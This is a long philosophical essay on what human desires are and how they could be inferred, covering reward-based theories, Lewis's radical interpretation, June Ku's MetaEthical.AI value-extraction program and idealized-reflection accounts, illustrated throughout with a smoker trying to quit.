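Muehlhauser thought the disagreement between the systems might be good news. People's choices violate the axioms that a utility function requires, and he suggested this could be because three systems contribute conflicting values to each choice. A person might still have something like a utility function in her model-based system, which would show in her behaviour if the other two systems were not also contributing. His first impression was that, on reflection, he might embrace an extrapolation of the model-based system's preferences as his own values. He would reject the other two systems' outputs as coming from "dumb systems" that evolved because they were simple to compute.

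This has some merit, because a cached value is an estimate of future reward, and when someone poisons the cheese, the estimate is wrong. Siding with the planning system in that case corrects an error by the model-free system's own standard. The error doesn't make the model-free system irrational. Drummond and Niv (2020), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, reject the picture of a devil and an angel on our shoulders and say that both systems use rational algorithms to look for the best course of action. It is less clear what would make a Pavlovian response a mistake, since a response such as approaching food is not an estimate of anything.

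Muehlhauser cautioned that nobody knew how the three systems' outputs combined to produce a choice, how the systems interacted beforehand, or whether the model-based system used anything like a coherent utility function. The last gap is a big one, because if the system has no such function, there is nothing for the other systems to obscure. He also thought it was too early to tell whether the idea would help with coherent extrapolated volition, AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to have a powerful AI act on an idealized version of what people want.

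Yudkowsky was wary. Muehlhauser's original post said that Yudkowsky would feel as if someone had left an enormous gift basket at his front door. Yudkowsky objected that he had said something significantly different. He had said he would be suspicious. Keeping only the part with the coherent utility function sounded to him like the right answer and would make the problem much easier, but he thought someone would then announce that "Love and friendship were actually in the other two!" Muehlhauser corrected the post and included the objection.

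Yudkowsky had no evidence that love and friendship were in the other two systems, but he didn't need any, because Muehlhauser had no evidence that they weren't. There is also some reason to doubt that a planning system could work alone. It has to put a value on the outcome at the end of each branch it searches, and Dayan and Berridge note that these values can come from memories of past experience. The smoker can use her planning system to work out which bus to catch to spend an evening with her sister, but her sense that the evening is worth the journey may come from how she has felt in her sister's company before. Those feelings may depend on the systems Muehlhauser proposed to leave out.

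One reader worried that a world built to satisfy our planned desires would not be much fun, because many people may get a lot of their enjoyment from instinctive and Pavlovian actions. Muehlhauser replied that on reflection we would want our minds redesigned so that we took pleasure in getting what we want. He may be right, but his reply, like his original proposal, relies on reflection to choose between the systems. Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, thought we would, on reflection, reject most of what all three systems produce. Muehlhauser gives no way of choosing a system by brain science alone, though brain science can describe each one.

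### Desire as reward

Schroeder's theory is bolder because it defines desire without reference to whether the person would endorse it. In the version he and the philosopher Nomy Arpaly published in 2014, to desire something intrinsically is "to constitute P as a reward", where P is the thing desired. A reward, in their sense, is something that triggers a particular kind of learning. Roughly, a person wants something for its own sake if her brain is set up so that representing it as happening contributes to a learning signal.

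In *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, Pober (2024) retells an example about Juan, an inexperienced dancer. Juan steps back as his partner steps forward, and she smiles. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, he becomes more likely to take that step again. According to the reward theory, he desires the smile in some sense, probably because it signifies her approval, which he desires for its own sake. He can still have this desire while he is asleep. Pober compares a standing desire like this to a light bulb, which is there whether or not it is switched on.

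The theory deals well with a problem for the view that desires are dispositions to act. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from this and can give no reason for doing it. It seems wrong to say that he wants the radios on. Arpaly and Schroeder can agree, because a disposition to turn on radios does not by itself make it a reward for the radios to be on.

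If a desire's strength depends on how much learning its satisfaction would drive, the desire can also stay equally strong while its effects vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who desires a child's welfare but is less disposed to act on that desire when he is sleepy or in low spirits. He probably does not care less about the child at those times. On this account, tiredness can weaken the desire's influence on what he does without weakening the desire itself. The smoker might likewise want to quit just as much at six in the evening as she did at breakfast.

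A review of Schroeder's 2004 book *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects to his use of the word "reward". In the ordinary sense, a reward is something a person has deserved or consciously worked for, and being rewarded naturally seems to mean being given something one desires. In the technical sense, a reward is whatever drives reinforcement learning. Schroeder needs these to be the same thing for a theory of reinforcement to also reveal the nature of desire. He can reply that his argument doesn't depend on the word, since he and Arpaly also claim that the reward system does what we expect desires to do, such as causing action. But that claim depends on the neuroscience, and Pober notes that some researchers question whether the circuit Schroeder identified computes reward at all.

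Pober accepts that desires are states of the reward system but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong states. He says the system tracks both the reward a person is receiving now and the reward she can expect next. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with the state that registers received reward. For example, Marge is disgusted by the thought of frog legs, but she tries them to please her host and loves them. Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. Years later he buys one, his mouth watering, and finds it far too sweet. By Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, Marge had desired frog legs all along and Homer did not desire the Milky Way.

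This sounds wrong, but Pober admits that it doesn't refute Arpaly and Schroeder's view. They can say that Marge always desired something like food that tastes of chicken, and falsely believed that frog legs didn't taste of it. Pober's better argument is that desires are supposed to move people to get things they do not yet have, and a state that registers reward on receipt comes too late to do that. In the smoker's case, r occurs only when she smokes, while V is already high when she sees the sign. He therefore identifies desires with the states behind *expected* reward.

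Arpaly and Schroeder had considered and rejected the idea that desires are expectations, because an expectation is a prediction, which is true or false, and a desire for a cigarette is neither. Pober denies that this rules the idea out, because he sees no good reason why desires cannot represent things.

The disagreement matters most in addiction. According to Pober, both sides accept that an addict's reward system persistently predicts more reward from the drug than it delivers. Suppose the smoker's brain keeps predicting a reward of 10 from a cigarette that now gives her 3. For Arpaly and Schroeder, the prediction is not part of her desire, so addiction has distorted something other than what she wants. They conclude that this distortion can reduce her responsibility for smoking. For Pober, the inflated prediction is part of the desire, so that argument for excusing her fails. Measuring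 both numbers perfectly would not settle whether the prediction is part of her desire. Pober better explains why she buys the cigarette, while Arpaly and Schroeder's theory seems closer to what would satisfy her once she had it.

### Where rewards come from

So far we have taken the reward r as given. In a laboratory the experimenter supplies it, and in a video game the score does. Elsewhere the brain receives sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and has to work out for itself how rewarding they are. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, call this "the reward paradox".

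Evolution must be part of the answer, since it gave animals built-in mechanisms for needs such as food and rest. *Pleasure and Desire*, a post on a philosophy blog, argues that pleasure represents adaptive value and can be unconscious, as with the reward signals that the gut sends to the brain in response to sugar and fat. But this does not explain why a hamburger is worth less to a committed vegetarian, or to someone nervous before an exam.

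Juechems and Summerfield start from the way the body regulates itself. The brain represents a desired state, or *setpoint*, on several scales such as food and water, along with the person's present state. An action is rewarding if it brings her closer:

reward = distance from the setpoint before − distance after

Suppose someone is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Her straight-line distance from her setpoint is √(3² + 4²) = 5. One unit of water reduces that distance to √(3² + 3²), or about 4.24, for a reward of 0.76. One unit of food reduces it to √(2² + 4²), or about 4.47, for a reward of 0.53. So she should drink first. If she were only 1 unit short of water, the same drink would give a reward of about 0.16, because the reward depends on how far she is from her setpoint.

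They extend this to goals that people learn, such as financial stability or moral worth. In their example, a student decides to become a lawyer and then does what brings her closer to it, like studying for her exams and turning down invitations. She does not have to compare every possible future career by its total reward. They also cite a finding that taxi drivers tend to go home once they have earned a fixed amount, even when there are plenty of customers. A driver who only wanted to maximize his income would work longest on the best days.

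Juechems and Summerfield do not claim that all behaviour works like this. Animals will drink saccharin water, which has no nutritional value, and people take another bite of dessert when they are full. In standard reinforcement learning, people choose goals for the reward they expect, but if reward is progress towards a goal, using it to explain where the goal came from is circular. Goals might develop from simpler needs, or come from friends and advertising. Juechems and Summerfield concede that "we do not know how goals are computed" and suspect that the process is at least partly arbitrary.

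Haas leaves the source of reward open. She argues that the mind constantly engages in *valuation*, an automatic process that assigns reward and value to things in light of the person's goals and circumstances. Valuation helps select what to look at, remember and do. For example, when experimenters show a different image to each eye, people are more likely to see the one associated with a reward. Haas defends the modest thesis that the mind evaluates things as well as representing facts about them. She does not commit to the stronger thesis that evaluation comes before perception, thought and movement, because she thinks it still lacks evidence.

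Haas does not say that valuations are desires, and she leaves the relation between them for others to work out. Her coffee example suggests why the relation is complicated. She values a cup of coffee first thing in the morning, when she wants a productive day, but not late at night, when she wants to sleep. The coffee's value depends on her goal, so anyone inferring her desires from the valuation would already need to know something about her desires.

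### What trains a brain and what the brain comes to pursue

A trained brain may pursue something other than the signal that trained it. For example, a girl's father might praise her whenever she plays chess well. The praise is rewarding, so she plays more. Thirty years later, after her father has died, she still studies old games at night, though nobody will ever ask her about them. Praise helped make her a chess player, but she now wants chess itself. She might also refuse a drug that she knows would produce a stronger reward signal than chess ever has. If the signal were her goal, she ought to take the drug.

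Arpaly and Schroeder can say that she desires chess for its own sake if chess has become a reward in its own right. Pober notes that a cue which at first only predicted a reward can come to be intrinsically desired. Arpaly and Schroeder can also say that the drug would activate her learning system without giving her anything she desires. But their theory ties her desire for chess to learning. If good games stopped contributing to any learning signal, they would have to say that she no longer wanted chess for its own sake, even if she sought out good games as deliberately as ever. Pober's theory is closer to the goals of the trained brain, because it depends on what she has come to expect. But it would have the same implication if her reward system no longer predicted any reward from a good game.

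The distinction raises a problem for Muehlhauser about what the hidden utility function contains. In standard model-based learning, planning means searching for the actions that lead to the most of the same reward that trains the habits. The planning system can take into account that the cheese is poisoned, but it still maximizes that reward. If nicotine is rewarding enough to the smoker, planning with accurate information could still favour buying the packet. To produce the answer Muehlhauser might hope for, the system would need to plan from a goal like being free of cigarettes, and someone would then have to explain how it got that goal and why the goal should take precedence over the reward.

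Juechems and Summerfield argue that the goal determines the reward, which reverses the usual order. Once the smoker resolves on Sunday to quit, each evening without a cigarette becomes progress, and walking past the shop can be rewarding in a way it wasn't on Saturday. On Haas's account, the smoker's valuations would change too, because they depend on what she is trying to do. On either account, a scan on Monday could show how her brain now values the packet, but it would measure the effects of a goal she had already adopted.

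## Finding the beliefs and desires that best explain the whole person

If the smoker's resolution to quit changes how her brain values a packet, an observer has to know about the resolution before he can interpret the scan. He also has to know what she believes about cigarettes, the shop and her chances of quitting. The third version of the empirical approach therefore tries to work out her beliefs and desires together. On this view, they are whichever beliefs and desires best explain all the facts about her, including her choices, words, brain and history.

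### One choice, two explanations

Suppose the smoker will pay up to 3 units of value for a raffle ticket. She may think she has a 0.3 chance of winning a prize worth 10 to her (0.3 × 10 = 3), or a 0.6 chance of winning a prize worth 5 (0.6 × 5 = 3). Her choice fits both explanations and many others, since a lower value for the prize can always offset a higher chance of winning it.

Observing more choices can help. If the observer offers her either the prize for certain or something worth 7 to her, she will take the prize if it is worth 10 to her and the alternative if it is worth 5. Once he knows what the prize is worth to her, he can work out what chance she thinks she has of winning it.

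This doesn't always work, however. Suppose the smoker believes that cigarettes seriously harm only people with vulnerable lungs, and she doesn't know whether she is one of them. One observer thinks she puts the chance at 0.3, and values a year of smoking at −10 if her lungs are vulnerable and at 4 if they aren't. Another thinks she puts the chance at 0.6, and that the two values are −5 and 7. A year of smoking has the same expected value for both:

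0.3 × (−10) + 0.7 × 4 = −0.2

0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × 7 = −0.2

The second observer has doubled the first probability and halved its value. He has also cut the other probability from 0.7 to 0.4 and multiplied its value by 1.75. If he rescales the values for all her other options in the same way, the two observers will agree about every choice she makes with her present beliefs, because nothing she does can change which kind of lungs she has. But the first observer thinks she considers illness unlikely and dreads it, while the second thinks she considers it likely and minds it less.

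Her doctor would want to know which account is right. If the true chance is 0.6 and she believes him when he tells her, the value of smoking falls to −4.4 on the first account and does not change on the second. He could decide between the accounts by watching what she does next, but only if he assumes that he knows what she believes after their conversation.

If the observers ask her and she says "about three in ten", that seems to favour the first observer. But he has to know what she means by those words and whether she is sincere, and we usually work out what people mean partly from what we think they believe. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that an interpreter who starts without knowing a speaker's language must work out what she means and some of what she believes at the same time. He compared this to decision theory, where a choice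 also depends on both probabilities and values.

### Karl

In *Radical Interpretation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1974) imagined that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, but nothing about his mind. We know how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what every particle in his body is doing, and his whole physical history. We also know what would have happened to him physically in other circumstances. Lewis calls these physical facts P.

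From P we have to work out three things, which Lewis calls Ao, Ak and M. Ao is Karl's beliefs and desires as we would put them in our language. Ak is the same beliefs and desires as Karl would put them in his. M is what Karl's sentences mean. His beliefs and desires come in degrees and can change over time.

Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts make it true that Karl believes one thing and wants another; he did not intend this as a method for psychologists. He assumed that the physical facts determine Karl's beliefs and desires as far as anything does, so two physically identical Karls could not want different things. P contains far more than any brain scanner could provide, so if P still gives no single answer to what Karl wants, better instruments will not help.

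To work out Karl's desires from P, Lewis needs rules about how beliefs, desires, behaviour and evidence normally fit together. He takes these from common sense, because he thinks our everyday understanding of people gives "belief" and "desire" their meaning. If the rules included scientific discoveries that go beyond common sense, he thinks they would no longer be about belief and desire. This is nearly the opposite of Schroeder's view that scientists can discover what desire is. For Lewis, facts about dopamine belong in P and may help show which desires Karl has, but they can't show what it is to have a desire.

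Two of Lewis's six rules matter most for working out Karl's desires. Under the *Rationalization Principle*, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, that should be a good thing given what he believes and wants. More precisely, nothing else he could have done at that moment should have a higher expected utility. Lewis counts only raw movement as what Karl does. Describing Karl as signing a cheque would already assume something about his intentions, so P includes only the fact that his fingers moved along certain paths with a certain force.

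The other is the *Principle of Charity*, which requires us to interpret Karl as believing what he ought to believe and desiring what he ought to desire. A crude version would give him our own beliefs and desires wherever possible. Lewis prefers a version that allows for differences in experience. The same method of learning from evidence should lead roughly to our beliefs given our evidence and to Karl's beliefs given his. The same basic values should also produce roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and Karl's desires when combined with his beliefs. The match need only be rough because upbringing also has an effect, and Karl's may have taught him to like raw eel.

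Charity can settle the dispute about the smoker's lungs. Suppose a reliable test put her chance of having vulnerable lungs at 30%, and she has no reason to doubt it. Charity then favours the observer who thinks she believes the chance is 30%. Once her beliefs are settled, we can infer from her choices how much she minds the risk. Charity about her values might favour the same observer, if most of us would mind serious illness as much as he thinks she does.

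The other four rules concern language. The *Principle of Truthfulness* implies that if "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl should want to avoid saying it when there is no lion, and he should expect the people he talks with to want the same. The *Principle of Generativity* requires the meanings of his sentences to follow from a finite and preferably simple set of rules. The *Manifestation Principle* is that he should normally be disposed to say what he believes, unless he has a reason to hide it. The *Triangle Principle* requires his beliefs and desires to be the same whether he expresses them in his language or we express them in ours.

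Under these rules, the smoker's words are evidence but not decisive. An interpreter has to explain why she said "I want to quit" and also why she bought the eight packets. If the interpreter concludes that she has no wish to quit, there would have to be some other reason she told her doctor and her sister that she did, such as wanting their approval. An interpreter who concludes that she always wants most to quit would have to treat the purchases as failures of rationality.

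### How much charity

Lewis compares his approach with one he takes largely from Davidson, in which we start with charity about Karl's beliefs, use his speech to find out which sentences he accepts, and then adjust his beliefs and the meanings of his words to fit each other. We consider the rest of his behaviour, and most of his desires, only after that. Lewis objects that this relies too much on language. He would rather start with everything Karl does and all the evidence Karl has had, treat speech as one more kind of behaviour, and work out what Karl's words mean afterwards. If the problem can't be divided into steps, we could instead try every complete interpretation and keep those that best satisfy all six rules.

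In a passage Lewis quotes, Davidson says that we should look for a theory on which Karl is "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", all by our own standards. In *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, the philosopher Colin McGinn (1986) objects that if interpretation had to be charitable in Davidson's way, traditional sceptical worries about the external world and other minds would never arise, which he considers absurd. The objection has less force against Lewis's version, which allows someone with misleading evidence to have badly mistaken beliefs. For example, the smoker should believe that cigarettes are harmless if everyone she trusts has told her so.

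Charity about desires is harder to defend than charity about beliefs. Karl's evidence can give us a reason to think he believes something, but there may be no similar evidence for what he ought to want. Lewis anticipated the complaint that what Karl ought to desire is only our opinion, and asked in reply whether we should go by an opinion we don't hold. That is reasonable if we can't interpret Karl without some opinion. But it means two interpreters with the same complete physical information and different values might disagree about what he wants.

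In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Edward Elliott reads Lewis as holding that people are rational enough to make sense, and that they mostly do roughly what their beliefs and desires recommend. The smoker can therefore sometimes act against her own wishes, but not all the time in every area of life. Elliott thinks critics often attack a caricature of Lewis, in which the correct interpretation is the one that makes a person as rational as possible.

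Elliott also explains why Lewis did not need a separate brain state for each desire. Lewis treated a person's whole system of beliefs and desires as the basic unit, and compared assigning contents to it with assigning numbers to temperatures. The numbers help us keep track of how temperatures relate to each other, but a hot object does not contain a number. Similarly, if one system tends to cause more coffee-seeking than another, we can say that, other things equal, it gives a higher utility to having coffee. The smoker could therefore have a wish to quit even if a scientist could not find that wish in her brain.

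Robert Williams gives rationality a larger role in his 2020 book *The Metaphysics of Representation*. He first explains what perceptions and intentions represent in terms of those states' functions. He then says the correct assignment of beliefs and desires is the one that makes the person most rational overall, given what she perceives and how she is disposed to act. Rationality here includes responding properly to evidence and reasons as well as being consistent.

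Consistency alone would permit strange interpretations. Suppose Sally sees a tomato and picks it. We could say that she believes it is a lump of mud and that she wants mud, and her action would make sense. Williams can reject this interpretation because her experience gives her no reason to believe that the tomato is mud. In *Reply to critics*, he returns to the problem of "twisted" interpretations of Sally's concepts.

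To do this, Williams includes facts about which beliefs and actions are *justified* in his theory. This helps rule out strange interpretations, but it also means the physical facts are not enough by themselves. Lewis called folk psychology's distinction between rational and irrational descriptive. If he is right, an interpreter can apply our everyday standard of rationality without endorsing it, much as an anthropologist can report what a tribe considers polite. But Lewis's rule about what Karl ought to desire is hard to read this way, because he tells us to use our own opinion. An interpreter could also choose a different standard. Siantonas (2023) proposes that the correct interpretation is the one on which a person is best disposed to *know* things.

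### Ties and exceptions

The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that there may be no single correct translation of a language. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, the wider version of this idea is that there can never be one uniquely correct way to work out what someone means and believes. Lewis accepted that we can often analyse the same sentences into parts in more than one way. He also accepted that sometimes no interpretation satisfies every rule, and different compromises are equally good. His example was the confused desires of a compulsive thief. The smoker may be another.

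But Lewis refused to accept that two interpretations could satisfy all the rules perfectly and still disagree about what Karl believes or wants. If anyone proved that they could, he said, that would only prove that we had not yet found all the rules. His position, which he called a credo, is therefore hard to refute, and it rests on the hope that common sense contains enough rules to settle every such case.

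In the *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis decided that he should not have considered Karl in isolation. His example is a model of pocket calculator in which a certain hardware state means that a particular number is in register 17. If a defect gives that state different effects in one calculator, we still say that the number is in register 17, because that is what the state means in that model. Similarly, Karl might desire fame because he is in a state that counts as a desire for fame in most people, even if it does something unusual in him.

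This could help to explain the smoker. Suppose she is in a brain state that leads most people to give up smoking, but her addiction prevents it from having that effect. Considered alone, she might seem not to want to quit at all, but compared with other people, she has the same desire to quit, blocked by her addiction. However, the answer may depend on whether we compare her with all humans or only with long-term smokers, and Lewis admitted that the right group may be unclear. If the best schemes for interpreting people conflict, he thought we could credit Karl with only the desires they agree on or, more daringly, with all of them. The second option would give the smoker both desires, which would not help her sister decide what to do with the bank card.

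### Turning interpretation into an algorithm

June Ku, a programmer with a background in philosophy, has tried to write a theory of this kind as computer code. Her project, MetaEthical.AI, aims to specify an ethical goal for an AI. Ku assumes that computing power is unlimited and that the program already has a complete, fine-grained causal model of the world and of adult human brains. Lewis gave his imaginary interpreter similar resources. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (Ku, 2019) outlines the proposal.

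The program first looks for a *decision algorithm* in the brain, meaning a system of beliefs, preferences and rules for making decisions. It needs a way to translate brain states into states of the algorithm. The program must always get the same decision whether it lets the brain's physical processes run forward and then translates the result, or translates the initial brain state and then runs the algorithm.

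For example, suppose brain states 1 and 2 both translate as wanting a cigarette and believing that the shop is open, and states 3 and 4 both translate as intending to go in. If the algorithm moves from that desire and belief to that intention, states 1 and 2 must each cause state 3 or state 4. If state 2 would cause a state that translates as intending to go home, the translation fails. The requirement covers responses to all possible inputs, including ones the smoker will never receive, which rules out translations that fit only what she actually did. Ku adapted this part from the philosopher David Chalmers's account of when a physical system carries out a computation.

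Many translations would still pass, including a trivial one that gives every brain state its own label and explains nothing. The program therefore also favours algorithms that compress the brain's causal workings into a much shorter description. Other papers have argued that simplicity cannot identify a person's desires without further assumptions, and Ku adds some. The program favours algorithms that have coherent probabilities and choose suitable means to their ends, which is Ku's version of the principle of charity. It also favours algorithms that explain as much of the brain as possible.

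Ku's charity seems to assume less than Lewis's, because it requires coherence and sensible planning rather than desires like ours. Under it, we could find that someone wants something very odd. But coherence can conflict with brevity. One algorithm might describe the smoker's brain more briefly, while another portrays her as more coherent. Someone has to decide how to weigh brevity against coherence, because a complete model of her brain does not determine the weighting.

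The next step is to work out what the algorithm's states are about. Ku starts with sensory states, which refer to their own occurrence. More complicated ideas combine these using logic and causation, so the smoker's idea of the shop might be "whatever causes these sights and smells". According to Ku, a person can refer to something outside her head if, given how she reasons, this kind of description explains her brain and behaviour better than a description of her sensations alone.

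A reader objected that goals depend on what a system is connected to. The same thermostat switch could control a heater or an air conditioner, so we can't tell what the thermostat is for until we know which. Similarly, an AI that studied a human connected to a pleasure machine might conclude that humans value pleasant brain states, while one that studied our ancestors might conclude that they valued nutritious food. Ku agrees that what an idea refers to depends on the world, but thinks part of its meaning is a rule that does not. The same rule can pick out different things in different possible worlds. For example, "the cause of these sensations" might pick out a shop in one world and a simulation of a shop in another.

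The same reader pointed out that someone who could calculate the behaviour of every particle would not need beliefs and desires to predict what a person will do. So if we define the smoker's desires by the best explanation, we need to say for whom it is best. Ku responds to doubts about whether such states are real by arguing that physical states count as beliefs or desires when they play the right role. That may establish that the smoker has desires, but it doesn't settle which description of them is best. The best description for a doctor may be too coarse for a neuroscientist, even though neither is mistaken about her brain.

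### From her desires to her rational values

Besides the smoker's current desires, Ku's program looks for her *higher-order* preferences, which concern what to value and how to make decisions. She may think, for example, that she shouldn't want something merely because an advertisement made it look glamorous. Her *rational utility function* is the one her decision algorithm would arrive at if it made better decisions by such standards and no other influences distorted her values.

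Ku first tried to extract these standards and apply them directly, but came to think that the brain was too messy for this. In the later version, the program simulates every way the smoker could continue and combines the values of all these future selves. A future self counts more if she has done well by the smoker's own standards, if she is still recognizably the same agent, and if that future is likely.

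Here is a much simplified version with invented numbers. In one future, the smoker thinks carefully by her own standards and comes to value smoking at −5. In another she thinks less carefully and values it at 2, and in a third a blow to the head changes her tastes and she values it at 5. If these futures have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the weighted average is −3.5 + 0.4 + 0.5 = −2.6, so her rational self is against smoking. If the weights are instead 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the average is 0.5, and her rational self is mildly in favour.

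The weights therefore matter a great deal. One reader asked how Ku could tell a distortion from a genuine change in values, since "One person's bias may be another person's taste." Ku replied that a distortion is any change that doesn't come from satisfying the person's higher-order standards. This definition is clear, but it depends on standards that can conflict. If the smoker thinks she should be moderate in all things and also that she should never give in to a craving, the program has to weigh one standard against the other. Ku says we can evaluate a standard only by other standards, unless it applies to itself.

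Readers also worried that this would remove what makes people individuals, or that people caught up in competition for status might want to freeze their present views. Ku does not believe that all agents share the same norms, and expects people's standards to overlap but differ in some ways. Ku also thinks the theory avoids the influence of status by following only changes that come from correct reasoning. Ku contrasts this with proposals to simulate a whole person thinking for a long time, which would also simulate her biases. But Ku's later version simulates whole future selves too, so its advantage depends on whether the program can give the biased selves little enough weight.

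Ku officially takes no position on what people's higher-order standards are, but suspects that they amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, in which a person revises her principles and particular judgements until they fit together. In that case the program would be close to idealized reflection, except that it would try to find the rules for her reflection in her brain instead of taking them from a philosopher.

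It is a long way from doing so. Ku said that around 42% of the procedures in the code had an automated test, mostly the easier ones with simple cases, and expected the remaining bugs to be fairly minor. Such tests can show that a procedure calculates what Ku intended, but not that the whole program would identify anyone's desires. When another reader doubted that we know how to calculate a rational self's values, Ku replied that only the exact measure of how far a description can be compressed was uncomputable, and that an approximation could replace it. Ku said the rest was computable in principle, though perhaps "super-duper exponentially exponential" in difficulty. A practical system would have to make its best guess from ordinary evidence about people.

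Writing the theory as code has made some of its mistakes easier to find. One reader noticed that the method for combining values ranked outcomes but could not compare a middling outcome with a 50/50 gamble between the best and the worst. Ku agreed and said the method would probably have to rank gambles as well. It would be harder to find such a specific gap in Lewis's theory, because he never says exactly how to balance his rules.

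### Inferring desires from other desires

Even a perfect interpretation of everything the smoker has done would leave out much of what she wants. She probably doesn't want a scorpion in her bedroom, but she may never have had the chance to show it. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the *value generalization problem*. It is more serious for an AI that can create situations nobody has faced before.

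One possible solution is to look for statistical patterns among people. De Font-Reaulx notes that Spotify can predict whether he will like a band he has never heard. But he doubts this would work for choices that depend heavily on one person's circumstances, or for new kinds of catastrophe, since there would be no earlier cases to learn from.

He argues instead that we can infer some of a person's desires from their other desires. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because it would threaten things the cousin presumably wants, such as good health. People want many things as means to other things, so if we know what someone wants for its own sake and what she believes leads to what, we can work out the rest of her desires.

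His main example is Miriam, who gets a flu shot because she doesn't want flu. An observer who uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might conclude that being vaccinated is rewarding for her, and a utility function that only ranks her options can't express her reason for wanting the shot. An observer who understands that reason can take her flu shot as evidence that she wants to avoid flu, and that wish as evidence that she would want a better vaccine.

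De Font-Reaulx proposes a formula for the value V of an outcome o:

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every outcome x that o affects

Here r(o) is what o is worth for its own sake. The impact of o on x is the expected value of what happens with respect to x if o occurs, minus its expected value if o doesn't occur. When x either happens or doesn't, this simplifies to:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x if o) − P(x if not o)]

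Suppose avoiding flu is worth 100 more to Miriam than catching it, and she thinks vaccination raises her chance of avoiding it from 0.80 to 0.95. The impact is 100 × 0.15 = 15. She dislikes the injection itself by 2, so being vaccinated is worth 13 to her overall. If she instead believed she was already immune, the impact would be 0 and being vaccinated would be worth −2, so she should stay at home.

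The probabilities have to reflect what vaccination would *cause*. If cautious people get more flu shots and wash their hands more often, vaccinated people might get less flu even if the vaccine did nothing. De Font-Reaulx therefore recommends imagining that someone intervenes to vaccinate Miriam without changing the earlier causes.

De Font-Reaulx offers an argument and a formula, but reports no experiment to test them. We do seem to learn about many desires in this way, which would explain how we can predict what strangers want. But as with the raffle ticket, different combinations of beliefs and desires can fit the same behaviour. Miriam would also value the vaccine's effect at 15 if avoiding flu were worth only 50 to her and she thought the vaccine raised her chances of avoiding it by 0.30. De Font-Reaulx recognizes this problem and suggests using what we already know about a person to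 decide which values are likely. This helps when that knowledge is good, but a mistake in it can affect everything inferred from it.

His examples also don't fully support his conclusion that human values are not irreducibly complex. The formula explains why Miriam wants a vaccination, given that she wants to avoid flu. It doesn't explain what she wants for its own sake, and those desires could still be numerous and hard to predict. Some valuations in the brain also don't follow a person's current beliefs, because cached values can persist after beliefs change.

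De Font-Reaulx ends with a case very close to hers. Someone values smoking because he falsely believes it has almost no effect on his health, and otherwise would not smoke. Suppose smoking is worth 6 to him for its own sake, serious illness is worth −100 to him, and he thinks smoking raises his risk of it by 0.01. By the formula, smoking is worth 6 − 1 = 5 to him. If it actually raises his risk by 0.10, it would be worth 6 − 10 = −4 to him once he knew. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help him get what he wants now or what he would want with more accurate beliefs, and leaves the question open.

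## Defining desires by what a person would want after ideal reflection

Defenders of idealized reflection would say that a man who smokes because he thinks cigarettes are nearly harmless is making a mistake by his own standards, since he already cares about his health. They think such mistakes are common, because people want many things they know little about and often stop wanting them when they learn more.

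Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, although they are incompatible and the marriage would make her unhappy. Ignorance can also keep people from wanting things they would enjoy. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it, yet love it when he tries it.

People can be wrong about their own motives too. The online entry *normative extrapolated volition* describes someone who wants green shoes outlawed and believes he wants this out of kindness. If he could read a printout of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind.

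Tiredness and low spirits can also keep people from acting on what they care about. Michael Smith, in his part of the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), treats this as a failure of rationality. On his view, someone who judges an act desirable but has no motive to do it is irrational. So if the smoker judges at six in the evening that she should walk past the shop, but has no motive to do so, she is irrational by Smith's standard.

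Loeb (1995) finds two intuitions behind theories of this kind: that what is good for a person must be connected to what motivates her, and that her motivations get better when she understands the facts. Together, they make it natural to look for what would motivate her if she understood the facts. The first intuition is why these theories start with her own attitudes and not her doctor's. As Robert Noggle puts it in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, the goals by which we judge how well a person's life goes for her must not be completely alien to her own.

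This gives the smoker's sister a rule for the bank card. She should follow whichever request the smoker would stand by after thinking it through in good conditions. Receipts and brain scans might help her predict which request that is, but they would only be evidence, because the verdict the smoker would reach determines the correct answer.

### Who is idealized, and whose verdict counts

Richard Brandt's 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right* gives an unusually detailed account of how to improve a desire. The person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, without rewards, threats or moral pressure. Brandt called this process "cognitive psychotherapy" and considered a desire rational if it would survive the process or arise from it. A smoker, for example, would repeatedly picture the hospital ward and the relief of the first cigarette,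 then see what she still wanted.

Brandt expected that repeatedly reflecting on the facts would weaken desires people had acquired through accident or error. But a craving for nicotine need not depend on any error, so it might survive no matter how often the smoker reflected on the facts. By Brandt's test, the craving would then be rational, even if the smoker hated having it.

In a 1986 paper, Peter Railton made the improved person an adviser to the actual one. He describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who knows everything relevant about Lonnie's body and situation and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Lonnie's good depends on what Lonnie-Plus would want *Lonnie* to want, which is clear fluids, rather than on what Lonnie-Plus would like to drink.

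The smoker's ideal self might have no trouble carrying an unopened packet around all week. If the actual smoker imitated her, she would smoke the whole packet on the first evening. An ideal self who knew this would advise her to take a different road home.

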